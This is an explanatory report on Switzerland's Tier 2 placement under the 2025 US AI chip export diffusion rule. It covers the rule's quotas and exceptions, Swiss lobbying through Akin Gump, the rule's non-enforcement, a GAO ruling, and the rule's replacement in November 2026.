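# Switzerland and the US AI chip export "diffusion rule": Tier 2 classification in 2025

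## What the US rule allowed Switzerland to buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or diffusion rule, in 2025. The rule let 18 partner countries buy advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips almost freely and put a quota on most others, including Switzerland. BIS never enforced the quota. In May 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. For the four months before that, Swiss buyers still had to take the limits into account, and some of the published information about those limits was wrong.

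An advanced AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Developers connect thousands of them to train a model, which means feeding it data and adjusting its numerical parameters until its outputs are useful. They need more chips to run the model afterwards. The H100, from the US company Nvidia, was the usual standard of comparison in early 2025. BIS also controls chips that foreign factories make with US technology, so a Swiss buyer could not avoid the rule by ordering from Taiwan.

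Washington first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, to China, on the ground that Chinese military and intelligence services would use them for weapons design, military decision-making and mass surveillance. In 2023 it extended the restrictions to more countries. Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in places without controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited this when it decided to require a licence worldwide. BIS wanted the biggest clusters, which can train the most advanced models, to be located where it saw little risk of chips or models leaking to China. In its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the national security adviser Jake Sullivan identified those places as the United States and closely allied countries. The rule has so many exceptions because BIS also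 wanted ordinary commercial and scientific buyers elsewhere to keep getting chips.

BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of president, and it took effect the same day. The Federal Register, the US government's gazette, published the official text on 15 January. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, and data-centre operators had until January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements. The rule was an agency regulation, although Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* called it an executive order signed by President Biden. BIS issued it as an "interim final" rule, meaning that BIS put it into force first and took comments afterwards.

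The quota period began before companies had to comply with the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives 1 January 2025 as the first day of the count. The rule's preamble gives 13 January, but the regulation itself, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gives only the year, and twelve days would hardly have mattered. It is less clear which chips would have counted between January and May. Under the regulation, BIS was to add up the chips it had licensed for each country, and before 15 May a Swiss buyer ordinarily needed no licence. Read literally, the regulation would not have counted these early purchases, but the preamble refers to exports in general, which suggests that they would have counted. Chips delivered before 2025 were outside the count, including the 10,752 in Alps,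 the Swiss supercomputer that opened in autumn 2024.

### Three groups of countries

The 18 exempt countries, usually called Tier 1, were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said their governments had acted against diversion (the onward sale of chips to forbidden users) and their firms would use advanced AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies. Buyers there needed no licence but had to certify that they would follow certain conditions.

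Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists them, including Afghanistan, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Zimbabwe. BIS kept its existing policy of presuming that it would refuse license applications for these destinations.

All remaining countries were in Tier 2, which grouped Switzerland with India, Israel, Singapore and Yemen. Harithas (2025) noted this grouping in *The AI Diffusion Framework* and suspected that Swiss neutrality had something to do with it. Only 12 European countries were in Tier 1, and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union were not, including Austria, Poland, Portugal and Greece. CH++, a Swiss association that promotes science and technology, was therefore wrong when it complained in *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s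 AI Potential* that almost all other European countries were in Tier 1. Switzerland could fairly object, however, that its three big neighbours, Germany, France and Italy, were all exempt.

The Tier 1 exemption depended on where a buyer was headquartered as well as where the chips would be used. Both the buyer and its ultimate parent company had to have their headquarters in an exempt country. A Swiss firm with servers in Frankfurt would therefore still have needed a licence, or another exception, to buy chips for them.

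### The quota in chips

BIS measured chip exports by total processing performance (TPP) rather than by number of chips. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,824 (989 × 16). The worldwide controls covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count against the quota (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025, *Silent Saboteurs*). Buyers also needed no licence for chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards.

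Every Tier 2 country got the same quota whatever its size: 790 million TPP for the period from 2025 to 2027. In H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900

The quota averages about 16,600 a year, but BIS set no yearly limits, so Swiss buyers could have used all of it in 2025 and then had nothing more available under it until 2028.

CH++ put the quota at roughly 16,500 modern chips per year, which is correct to within one per cent. Swissinfo, citing CH++, mistakenly gave 16,500 as the total for all three years, which made the quota look a third of its real size. The same article equates 5.064 billion TPP with about 320,000 H100s, and at that rate the three-year quota of 790 million TPP equals about 50,000 H100s.

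Harithas priced 50,000 H100s, the size of the Swiss quota, at about $1.25 billion. Alps would have used about a fifth of the quota if it had counted. CH++, however, compared the quota with Elon Musk's plan for a cluster of a million chips, which is twenty times as many. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is between one country's quota and one of the largest private projects in the world, and it leaves out everything Switzerland could have obtained outside the quota.

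Because a more powerful chip has a higher TPP, the same quota covered fewer of the newer chips. By Harithas's conversion, it covered 21,987 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,192 GB300s. The 13,192 GB300s have the same combined TPP as the 50,000 older chips, so the total computing power allowed did not change, although Harithas treats this as a shrinking allowance. But the quota was fixed while everyone else's clusters grew, and Harithas cites an estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. A research centre that wanted to keep its place relative to Germany or France would have felt the effect well before 2027.

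The quota was only one of several ways in:

| Route | Who could use it in Switzerland | Limit | In H100s | Counted against the quota? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | Any eligible buyer | 790 million TPP for the country, 2025–2027 | 49,900 | Yes |
| Ordinary licence after government commitments | Any eligible buyer | Up to 1.58 billion TPP for the country | 99,800 | Yes, against the higher quota |
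| Small-order exception | Any eligible owner | 26.9 million TPP per owner per calendar year | 1,700 a year | No |
| Universal approval | Companies from exempt countries and the US | 7% of the company's worldwide AI computing power | Depends on the company | No |
| National approval | Swiss companies, among others | 5.064 billion TPP per company by 2027 | 320,000 | No |

### Licences, and how Bern could have doubled the quota

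To fill an order under the quota, the exporter had to apply to BIS for a licence and attach a purchase order for the actual quantity, so that nobody could reserve part of the quota on speculation. The licence would normally last one year. BIS would presume approval until the country reached 790 million TPP and refuse applications after that. It promised to publish a tally so that buyers could see how much was left.

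The rule did not divide a country's quota among its buyers. One big data-centre order could have used most of the Swiss quota, and a university applying a month later would have had no special claim to the rest. CH++ was right to worry about companies, start-ups and research institutes competing for one pool. The limit applied to the chips in the country at any one time, not to all the chips that had ever arrived, so a chip that broke, or that its owner sold abroad, made room for another.

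If a government gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips, BIS could as much as double its quota, to 1.58 billion TPP in Switzerland's case. The White House described these arrangements as aligning a country with the United States on export controls, technology security and clean energy. No country had the higher quota when the rule was published. A company could help start this process. If it wanted more than the quota allowed, it was to say so in its licence application and name the officials in its own government whom BIS should contact. Switzerland would have remained in Tier 2 even with a doubled quota, and Goujon and colleagues found no way in the rule to move from Tier 2 to Tier 1.

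### Small orders and the 60% estimate

For most Swiss buyers, the exception for small orders would have mattered more than the quota. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, an owner could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence, equivalent to just under 1,700 H100s a year, or about 5,100 over the three years. BIS confirmed that these chips did not count against the country's quota. The limit covered everything one owner received in a year from all sellers combined, although the White House fact sheet's reference to "chip orders" of up to roughly 1,700 sounds like a limit on each order.

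The conditions were light. The buyer had to certify that it was within its limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, the exporter also had to notify BIS beforehand. The exception did not cover sales through distributors, which could have inconvenienced smaller customers who buy that way. The limit applied to the ultimate parent, so the subsidiaries of a group shared one allowance. It is unclear from the wording how this would have applied to the two federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne. If BIS had treated the Swiss Confederation as the parent of both, they would have shared a limit of 1,700 chips a year.

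This exception invalidates the best-known Swiss estimate of the rule's effect. CH++ warned that if each of the 20 largest companies used just 500 chips, they would consume 60% of the annual quota (10,000 of about 16,500 chips). But 500 H100s come to only 7.9 million TPP, less than a third of what each company could have received in a year without a licence. If the 20 companies had bought directly from an exporter, they would have used none of the quota. Twenty companies with separate owners, each using the full exception, could have imported about 34,000 H100s a year, twice the quota's annual average.

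The estimate is more accurate for the newest hardware. By Harithas's conversion, a GB300 counts as nearly 60,000 TPP, so the yearly limit was about 450 GB300s. A company that wanted 500 would have needed a licence for the last 50 or so. That is still far from 60% of the quota.

### An American and a Swiss cloud company in Switzerland

For much larger purchases, the sensible route was to become a validated end user, a company that BIS had approved to receive chips for its data centres without individual licences. BIS offered two forms of this status, and the location of a company's headquarters determined which one it could get.

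"Universal" approval let companies from the United States and the 18 exempt countries build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3 under one authorisation. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the exempt countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A US cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide could have installed the equivalent of 70,000 in Switzerland, which is more than the entire Swiss quota, without any of them counting against that quota.

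A Swiss cloud company could not apply for that, however good its security. It could apply for "national" approval, which covered one country at a time. BIS gave each approved company its own allowance in each country, on a rising scale:

| Period | Allowance per company and country (million TPP) | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
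| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Each quarterly figure is the cumulative total a company could have installed by that date. BIS chose these totals to keep each company's cluster about twelve months behind what the agency expected the most advanced models to need. Several companies could have held national approval in the same country, each with a full allowance, and their chips would not have counted against the country's quota.

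On paper, an approved Swiss company had a large allowance at home. By 2027 it could have held more than six times the national quota, and an American competitor would have needed about 4.6 million H100s worldwide before its 7% allowance matched that. But the approval process was less favourable to the Swiss company. BIS undertook to decide complete applications for universal approval within 30 days "as appropriate" and to add no conditions beyond the published ones. It made neither promise for national approval, and it also asked for a list of the data centre's current and potential customers. The Swiss company's disadvantage was greater abroad. To expand into Germany, it would have needed a separate approval and faced the same ceiling there, while an American company could have built in Germany without limit so long as it kept half its computing power in the United States.

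Both kinds of company had to meet the same long list of security requirements. Their data centres had to satisfy FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and undergo a yearly outside audit. They had to vet staff and report their chip holdings twice a year. They also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese manufacturers. Harithas argues that the big American providers already worked within such systems and would have found much of this routine, which seems right. CH++'s view that many Swiss organisations would find the requirements challenging is also fair.

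The rule would have affected Swiss customers of American cloud companies less. BIS put no new limits on using AI models over the internet or on renting chips to run them. But without special permission, no approved company could train a closed model with more than 10^26 operations in Switzerland, or rent chips anywhere to a Swiss company for that purpose. Harithas puts that threshold at about ten times the computing used for GPT-4. A Swiss bank or hospital renting capacity in a US-owned data centre near Zurich would have stayed far below it.

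Only the company that owned the chips could apply for national approval, although Swissinfo reported that countries could. The allowance of 5.064 billion TPP therefore belonged to the company, not to Switzerland. The Swiss government's position could still matter. Under one passage in the regulation, Washington "may" seek assurances from the host government before it approves a company. Under another, in AGORA's copy of the security guidelines, companies from Tier 2 countries are eligible for national approval only if their government has an arrangement with the United States, and BIS can revoke the approval if either side ends that arrangement. If BIS had applied this stricter wording, no Swiss company could have had its 320,000 chips until Bern had reached an agreement with Washington.

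## How Switzerland tried to change its classification

In late January 2025, Economics Minister Guy Parmelin told NZZ am Sonntag that he found Switzerland's Tier 2 classification hard to understand and first had to learn the reasons for it. Swissinfo reported that he wondered whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow down development in Switzerland. He was already in contact with Washington and hoped to get the decision overturned. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today*, he argued that the restriction would also harm the United States, because the federal institutes of technology use the chips in work that produces innovations important to the Americans.

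The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given only its two general criteria, on diversion and on how a country's firms would use AI. It also published answers to common questions about the rule, but did not explain there why a particular country was in a particular group. In AGORA's copy of the regulation, the exemption refers to a list of named countries and contains no test that another country could pass to join them.

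Switzerland was never on the list of 18 countries with unrestricted access, which BIS created together with the rule. *Switzerland Today* also reported, incorrectly, that the US had removed Switzerland from that list. BIS left out most of the world, so there may never have been a specifically Swiss reason for the exclusion.

### Possible reasons for the placement

NATO membership does not explain which countries were exempt. Six of the 18 exempt countries were outside NATO: Australia, Ireland, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. Poland, Portugal and most other NATO members were in Tier 2.

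EU membership does not explain the classification either. Norway and the United Kingdom were exempt although they are not members, while most member states were not exempt. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members of the Parliament complained that the rule split the EU's single market into tiers, an argument that Switzerland, as a non-member, could not use.

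Harithas suspected that Switzerland was in Tier 2 because it is neutral. Austria and Malta, which are also neutral, were in Tier 2 as well. But BIS exempted Ireland, which is militarily neutral, and put Poland, Greece and the Baltic states in Tier 2 even though they are NATO members. Neutrality may have counted against Switzerland, but the list isn't enough to establish that it did.

A difference in export controls would fit BIS's criteria better, because the first criterion concerned diversion. There is some indirect evidence for such a difference. Switzerland had traditionally updated its control lists when the international export-control regimes agreed on changes, and by 2025 those regimes were deadlocked. A US official could have concluded that Swiss controls were falling behind. But EU members share an export-control regulation, and BIS exempted only some of them. It may have been judging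 how well each country enforced its controls rather than what the controls covered. This is an inference from the published criteria, not from any BIS statement about Switzerland.

The evidence for Parmelin's second suspicion, that Washington wanted to hold Switzerland back, is even weaker. The quota would have limited Swiss growth, but it was the same for every Tier 2 country, which suggests it wasn't aimed at the Swiss.

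### What the Swiss side argued

The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), the federal office that handles trade policy and export controls, first analysed the consequences. It also pointed to the research centres that American companies run in Switzerland, according to Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland*.

Rahul Sahgal, chief executive of the Swiss-American Chamber of Commerce, told Swissinfo that he expected the restrictions to damage trade relations and to hit research institutions hardest. He said American companies might invest less in Switzerland if research there suffered.

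CH++ called on Swiss policymakers to negotiate with the United States and asked for national planning in the meantime. It described Switzerland as a long-standing and reliable partner.

Most of these arguments were about how useful Switzerland was to the United States, and CH++ added that the country was trustworthy. None of them dealt with the diversion of chips to China. The public Swiss case included little about how Switzerland checked buyers or what it did about resale, which American officials worried about diversion would have wanted to know.

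The rule's design was another obstacle, because a Tier 2 country could double its quota but could not move into Tier 1 unless BIS amended its list. Harithas (2025) compares this to being able to upgrade to business class but not first class. An amendment was possible, since BIS was taking comments on the rule until 15 May.

### The contract with Akin Gump

On 5 March 2025, SECO hired Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld, a law firm and one of Washington's largest lobbying businesses. The contract is public because the US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires lobbyists for foreign governments to disclose their agreements, contacts and payments.

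The filing by Akin Gump (2025) includes the two-page engagement letter. Jürgen Boehler-Royett Marcano, the head of SECO's division for export controls on industrial goods, signed it for Switzerland. The firm agreed to try to persuade the US government to make Switzerland a Tier 1 country. The letter does not mention the doubled quota, the improvement the rule actually offered.

For $30,000 a month, Akin Gump was to do four things:

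- advise SECO on which Trump administration officials, members of Congress and congressional staff to approach
- meet those people, with or without Swiss officials
- prepare talking points and other documents
- draft comments to the US government on why Switzerland belonged in Tier 1

Akin Gump would charge extra for legal advice on other subjects, such as tariffs, billing by the hour at 20% below its standard rates.

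The Swiss public learned of the contract from the Tamedia newspapers about a month later. SECO confirmed the report on 8 April but said only that the firm was supporting Switzerland on "AI chips", and it did not answer a question about the cost, according to March-Anzeiger's *Seco engagiert US-Lobbyfirma für den Zugang zu KI-Chips aus den USA* (2025). The monthly fee was already public, because Akin Gump had filed the letter with the US Justice Department on 14 March.

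A short clause in the letter mentions tariffs as an example of separate legal advice that SECO might request. The newspapers overstated this clause when they reported that the contract covered possible lobbying against President Trump's new tariffs on Swiss goods. Both sides had agreed to the letter about four weeks before Trump announced those tariffs.

### Half a million francs, or about $105,000

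World Radio Switzerland's *Switzerland fights to keep access to AI chips* put the cost of the lobbying at half a million francs. That figure is not in the contract, whose monthly fee adds up to $360,000 a year. Half a million francs would have covered the fee for more than 16 months, since a franc was worth more than a dollar in spring 2025. The sum may have been a budget ceiling that left room for tariff advice, but World Radio Switzerland gave no breakdown.

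Actual spending was much lower. In Akin Gump's *Supplemental Statement* (2025), which covers the first half of the year, the firm reported three payments from SECO:

| Date received | Amount |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2025 | $34,791.73 |
| 19 May 2025 | $34,568.52 |
| 19 June 2025 | $35,577.69 |
| Total | $104,937.94 |

That is less than a fifth of the half a million francs reported in the press. Akin Gump also reported that its work for SECO ended on 30 June. The contract ran for almost four months and SECO had 60 days to pay each bill, so a fourth payment may have followed in the summer. Even then, the total would still have been far below the press figure.

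Each payment was about $5,000 above the monthly fee. Akin Gump described all three as for "services rendered", so the extra could have paid for hourly advice on tariffs or something else. Its reported expenses for SECO, mostly meals and the registration fee, came to $964, too little to account for the difference.

This was a small contract by the standards of Washington lobbying. The embassy of the United Arab Emirates, another Tier 2 country, paid the same firm $2.35 million in the same six months. That fee covered much more work, including on defence, sanctions and Congress as well as export controls. The firm also wrote to dozens of congressional offices on the embassy's behalf to arrange meetings about AI.

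### Whom the lobbyists reached

Akin Gump listed 41 contacts on SECO's behalf between 10 March and 10 June, 34 of which were emails asking for a meeting. Some of the emails sought a meeting for Helene Budliger Artieda, SECO's director, and others for Ambassador Ralf Heckner, Switzerland's envoy in Washington. On 8 May the firm began asking for meetings with Ivo Germann, who led SECO's foreign economic affairs directorate.

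The other seven entries record conversations about the rule: one on 10 March, three on 30 April and three on 7 May. Several may describe the same meeting, because the firm made separate entries for different participants elsewhere in the statement.

Nearly all the recorded lobbying contacts were with congressional staff, including aides to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. These staff could not change Switzerland's classification, but approaching them made some sense because Congress could put pressure on BIS, which had written the list and could have changed it. The records show no lobbying contacts with BIS, though Swiss officials may have spoken to it themselves.

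It is also unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ever received Switzerland's case in writing. Drafting comments was one of the four services in the contract, and BIS had received 67 comments on the rule by mid-May. Akin Gump did not mention submitting one in its account of its work for SECO.

### The Washington talks and the tariffs

Budliger Artieda travelled to Washington at least twice that spring, first in late March and again on Sunday 6 April for talks scheduled to last until Wednesday. Before one visit, a SECO spokesperson confirmed that she had an appointment with the Trump administration but could not yet give details, according to Swissinfo's *Top Swiss commerce official to meet with Trump administration*.

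By April, tariffs were a more urgent problem for Switzerland in Washington than chips. A few days before she arrived, the United States had announced a 31% tariff on Swiss goods. A 10% tariff on all exports to the United States was already in force, and the remaining 21 percentage points were due on 9 April, the last day of her visit. The tariff would have affected Swiss exporters at once, while the chip quota was more than a month from taking effect and many buyers could have avoided it through the exception for small orders.

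The stated purpose of her April trip was to prepare for a visit by President Karin Keller-Sutter and Parmelin, who were to attend the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank later that month. Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* reports that SECO did not say whom she met or what progress she made. She may well have raised the chip rule, since Akin Gump had been requesting meetings for her under a contract that covered only that rule. There is no public account of an American response.

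Switzerland was also asking the same administration for relief from a 31% tariff at the same time, which probably weakened its position by leaving it less to offer in return for better access to chips. This is a judgement, and neither SECO nor Parmelin described a trade-off between the two requests.

### The Swiss export-control amendment

On 2 April, in the same week as the tariff announcement, Switzerland's government (the Federal Council) announced changes to its export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Governments had long agreed on the lists of such goods in international regimes that work by consensus, but geopolitical tensions had blocked those regimes. Switzerland therefore revised its lists to match those of its key trading partners, without waiting for the regimes to agree. Baker McKenzie's *Swiss government announces amendment of dual use goods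 control lists* (2025) calls this a noteworthy departure from earlier practice.

The amendment may have been part of the campaign for Tier 1. It came four weeks after SECO, which was also responsible for export controls, signed its contract with Akin Gump. It also resembled the alignment with US export controls that the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists among the conditions for the doubled quota.

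The published reasons do not make that connection. Baker McKenzie attributes the change to the deadlock in the international regimes and the wish to keep pace with trading partners. The Quantum Insider's *Switzerland Expands Export Controls to Include Quantum Technologies* comes closest, citing a government statement that the change would help Swiss industry and research institutions keep their access to essential technologies. AI chips could be among those technologies, but the statement did not name them, and the article is about quantum computing. A government could want to match its partners' controls for many reasons, and the deadlock alone was a sufficient one.

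### What the effort achieved

Switzerland did not get into Tier 1. On 13 May, six days after the last conversation Akin Gump recorded, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule, as Morrison Foerster reported. This freed buyers in Switzerland and every other Tier 2 country, including Poland and Portugal, from the quota.

The list never changed in Switzerland's favour. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation checked in late July, still lists only the original 18 partners and the United States. Its section for countries that had earned a higher quota by giving assurances is empty. So BIS had not granted any country this smaller upgrade, and a Swiss request for it probably would not have succeeded before the withdrawal.

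Swiss lobbying could have added slightly to the pressure against the rule, but there is no evidence that it influenced the decision. Much bigger opponents were already fighting the rule. Euronews reported in *Biden administration's new rules on exporting AI chips provoke industry pushback* (2025) that the industry had objected within a day of the announcement. Members of the European Parliament had taken up the case of the 17 excluded EU countries in February.

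Akin Gump sent seven more requests for staff-level meetings on SECO's behalf in June, three to four weeks after BIS had announced the rule's withdrawal. The requests could still have mattered because the rule remained in the US regulations and BIS had promised a replacement, which could have sorted countries into groups again. Akin Gump recorded no meeting in response to those requests before the contract ended on 30 June.

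## Which US rules applied after May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It did not repeal the rule until 19 November 2026. For the 18 months in between, the requirements BIS enforced for Swiss buyers differed from those in the US regulations.

If a Swiss-owned company had ordered 5,000 H100s for its own data centre near Zurich, the order would have been about three times the annual limit under the small-order exception and would have used a tenth of the Swiss quota.

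| Date of export | What the regulations required | What BIS enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 May 2025 | Ordinarily no licence | The same |
| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | A licence that counted against the Swiss quota, or national approval for the company | Ordinarily no licence |
| From 19 November 2026 | Ordinarily no licence, unless the data centre will supply a lot of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries | The same |

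### The announcement of May 2025

In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave three reasons for rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". The third reason was close to Switzerland's own complaint, although BIS did not name any countries.

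Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries". He did not name them, so Swiss buyers could not rule out another list that placed Switzerland among the restricted countries.

The announcement was a press release, and a US agency needs a new regulation to remove an old one. BIS wrote only that it planned to publish such a regulation, and a replacement rule at some later date. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that BIS described the rescission as "announced" on its web page but "initiated" in the PDF version. The Commerce Department told GAO in January 2026 that it had meant "initiated". The diffusion rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department completed the rescission.

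In the meantime, a seller could ship the 5,000 chips to the company near Zurich without applying to BIS, and BIS would not object.

BIS kept enforcing its older controls. Since before the diffusion rule, it had required a licence for advanced AI chips for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company in Basel with a Chinese parent therefore still needed one. BIS reminded exporters of its older restrictions in May 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026).

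In guidance issued on the day of the announcement, BIS also warned of the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, so a Swiss buyer could not treat these as an easy substitute for Nvidia's. BIS also warned of possible consequences for anyone who let Chinese developers train or run their models on American chips.

### The draft replacement of early 2026

BIS took nine months to draft a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", which it sent on 26 February 2026 to the White House office that reviews regulations before publication. BIS had earlier described the project as rescinding "portions" of the diffusion rule and replacing it with a simpler framework, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal was therefore tied to agreement on a replacement.

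The government did not publish the draft, but Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that it would have required companies to get US permission for virtually all AI chip exports worldwide. According to a document that Alper and Nellis of Reuters saw, Washington was considering asking foreign countries for security guarantees or investment in American data centres before approving the largest exports, those of 200,000 chips or more.

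This would apparently have ended the exemption that Germany, France and Italy had under the diffusion rule, so Swiss buyers would no longer have been at a disadvantage to them. But a Swiss university ordering a few hundred chips might have needed permission, which it did not need under the diffusion rule's small-order exception. The conditions for 200,000 chips would have mattered less to Switzerland, since that is almost 19 times the number in the Alps supercomputer.

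BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after submitting it. *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the official notice gave no reason. A US official told Freifeld that the text "was always a draft and remains a draft". The company near Zurich could keep buying as before, and the quota stayed in the regulations.

### The Government Accountability Office's decision

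Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had meanwhile asked GAO whether BIS could set the diffusion rule aside by press release. Her request concerned the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject the rule through a special procedure.

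GAO answered on 12 May 2026 that the planned repeal was not yet a rule, because the Commerce Department had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. But it found that the announcement's instruction not to enforce the diffusion rule was a rule, and that BIS should have sent it to Congress.

The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. It cited a court test under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the decision-making process and has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when a private party may sue, not what Congress may review. GAO also saw nothing provisional about the instruction, which the department had not issued as a draft or opened for comment.

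The law exempts an agency's internal procedures if they do not substantially affect outsiders. GAO found that this instruction did, because it suspended licensing and reporting duties that companies would otherwise have had. The Swiss case supports this finding, since the instruction was the only reason a seller could ship 5,000 H100s to Zurich without a licence and expect no enforcement action.

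GAO's decision did not bring the quota into force. BIS kept to its policy, and it had not submitted the instruction to Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Congress could in principle have voted the instruction down, which would have removed the protection Swiss buyers relied on. But that was unlikely, because President Trump would have had to sign the resolution against his own administration's policy, or Congress would have had to override his veto.

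### What sellers and buyers risked

GAO's decision mattered more to the lawyers who had to approve sales. Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule was still in effect and that no legally valid act had released anyone from it. US authorities have five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a seller that shipped the 5,000 chips in June 2025 could, in theory, face a penalty until June 2030, under this administration or the next.

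The seller had to get the licence, but the buyer also faced some legal risk. Pillsbury pointed to complications under General Prohibition 10 of the US export regulations, which forbids anyone to buy, use, resell or service a controlled item while knowing that it was exported unlawfully. On a strict reading, the Swiss company could have broken US law by running its chips, and a maintenance firm could have done so by repairing them.

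BIS seems unlikely to bring such a case, because it had told the whole industry in writing that it would not enforce the rule. Pillsbury acknowledged that companies could argue they had relied on that statement, but still advised exporters to check each sale against the diffusion rule and decide how much risk to accept.

The precaution was easy for a small Swiss buyer. If it stayed within the small-order exception, it could give the seller the required certification, and the sale would comply with the regulations as written. The company near Zurich could not use the exception, so its seller would have had to apply for a licence under a rule that BIS was not applying.

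### The repeal of November 2026

BIS finally repealed the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule removes the worldwide licence requirement, and with it the need for a Swiss quota. (The text refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, following an executive order that changed the government's term.)

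BIS removed most of the diffusion rule, including several licence exceptions and the controls on AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But it kept applying its controls on foreign-made chips worldwide, so a Swiss company that buys chips from Taiwan must still follow US rules if it resells them abroad.

BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. But Swiss buyers now have the same basic access as German or French buyers.

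The new requirement can still affect Swiss companies abroad. If the company near Zurich builds a second data centre in Singapore, its supplier will need a licence for the chips, while an American competitor's supplier will not need one if it reports the shipment.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new chip licence requirements or a lower export-control status. Switzerland could therefore lose its licence-free access even if the US adopts no new worldwide framework. Its best protection is probably to show that it prevents diversion, which its public case for Tier 1 had hardly mentioned.

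The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This matters for any future Swiss lobbying because Akin Gump had spent most of its effort for SECO on congressional staff.

### Swiss data centres with Chinese customers

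The part of the November rule that limits remote use of advanced chips applies directly in Switzerland. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could therefore use them remotely in a third country, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

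A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The location of the data centre makes no difference. In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760

With newer hardware an operator reaches it much sooner, at about 200 GB300s.

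The threshold applies to the computing power these customers can use, so a large Swiss data centre with one small Chinese customer stays below it. But operators must add up the capacity of linked sites, meaning data centres that share work and data over a network. If a Swiss operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Zurich and another 400 at a linked site in Geneva, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the control applies.

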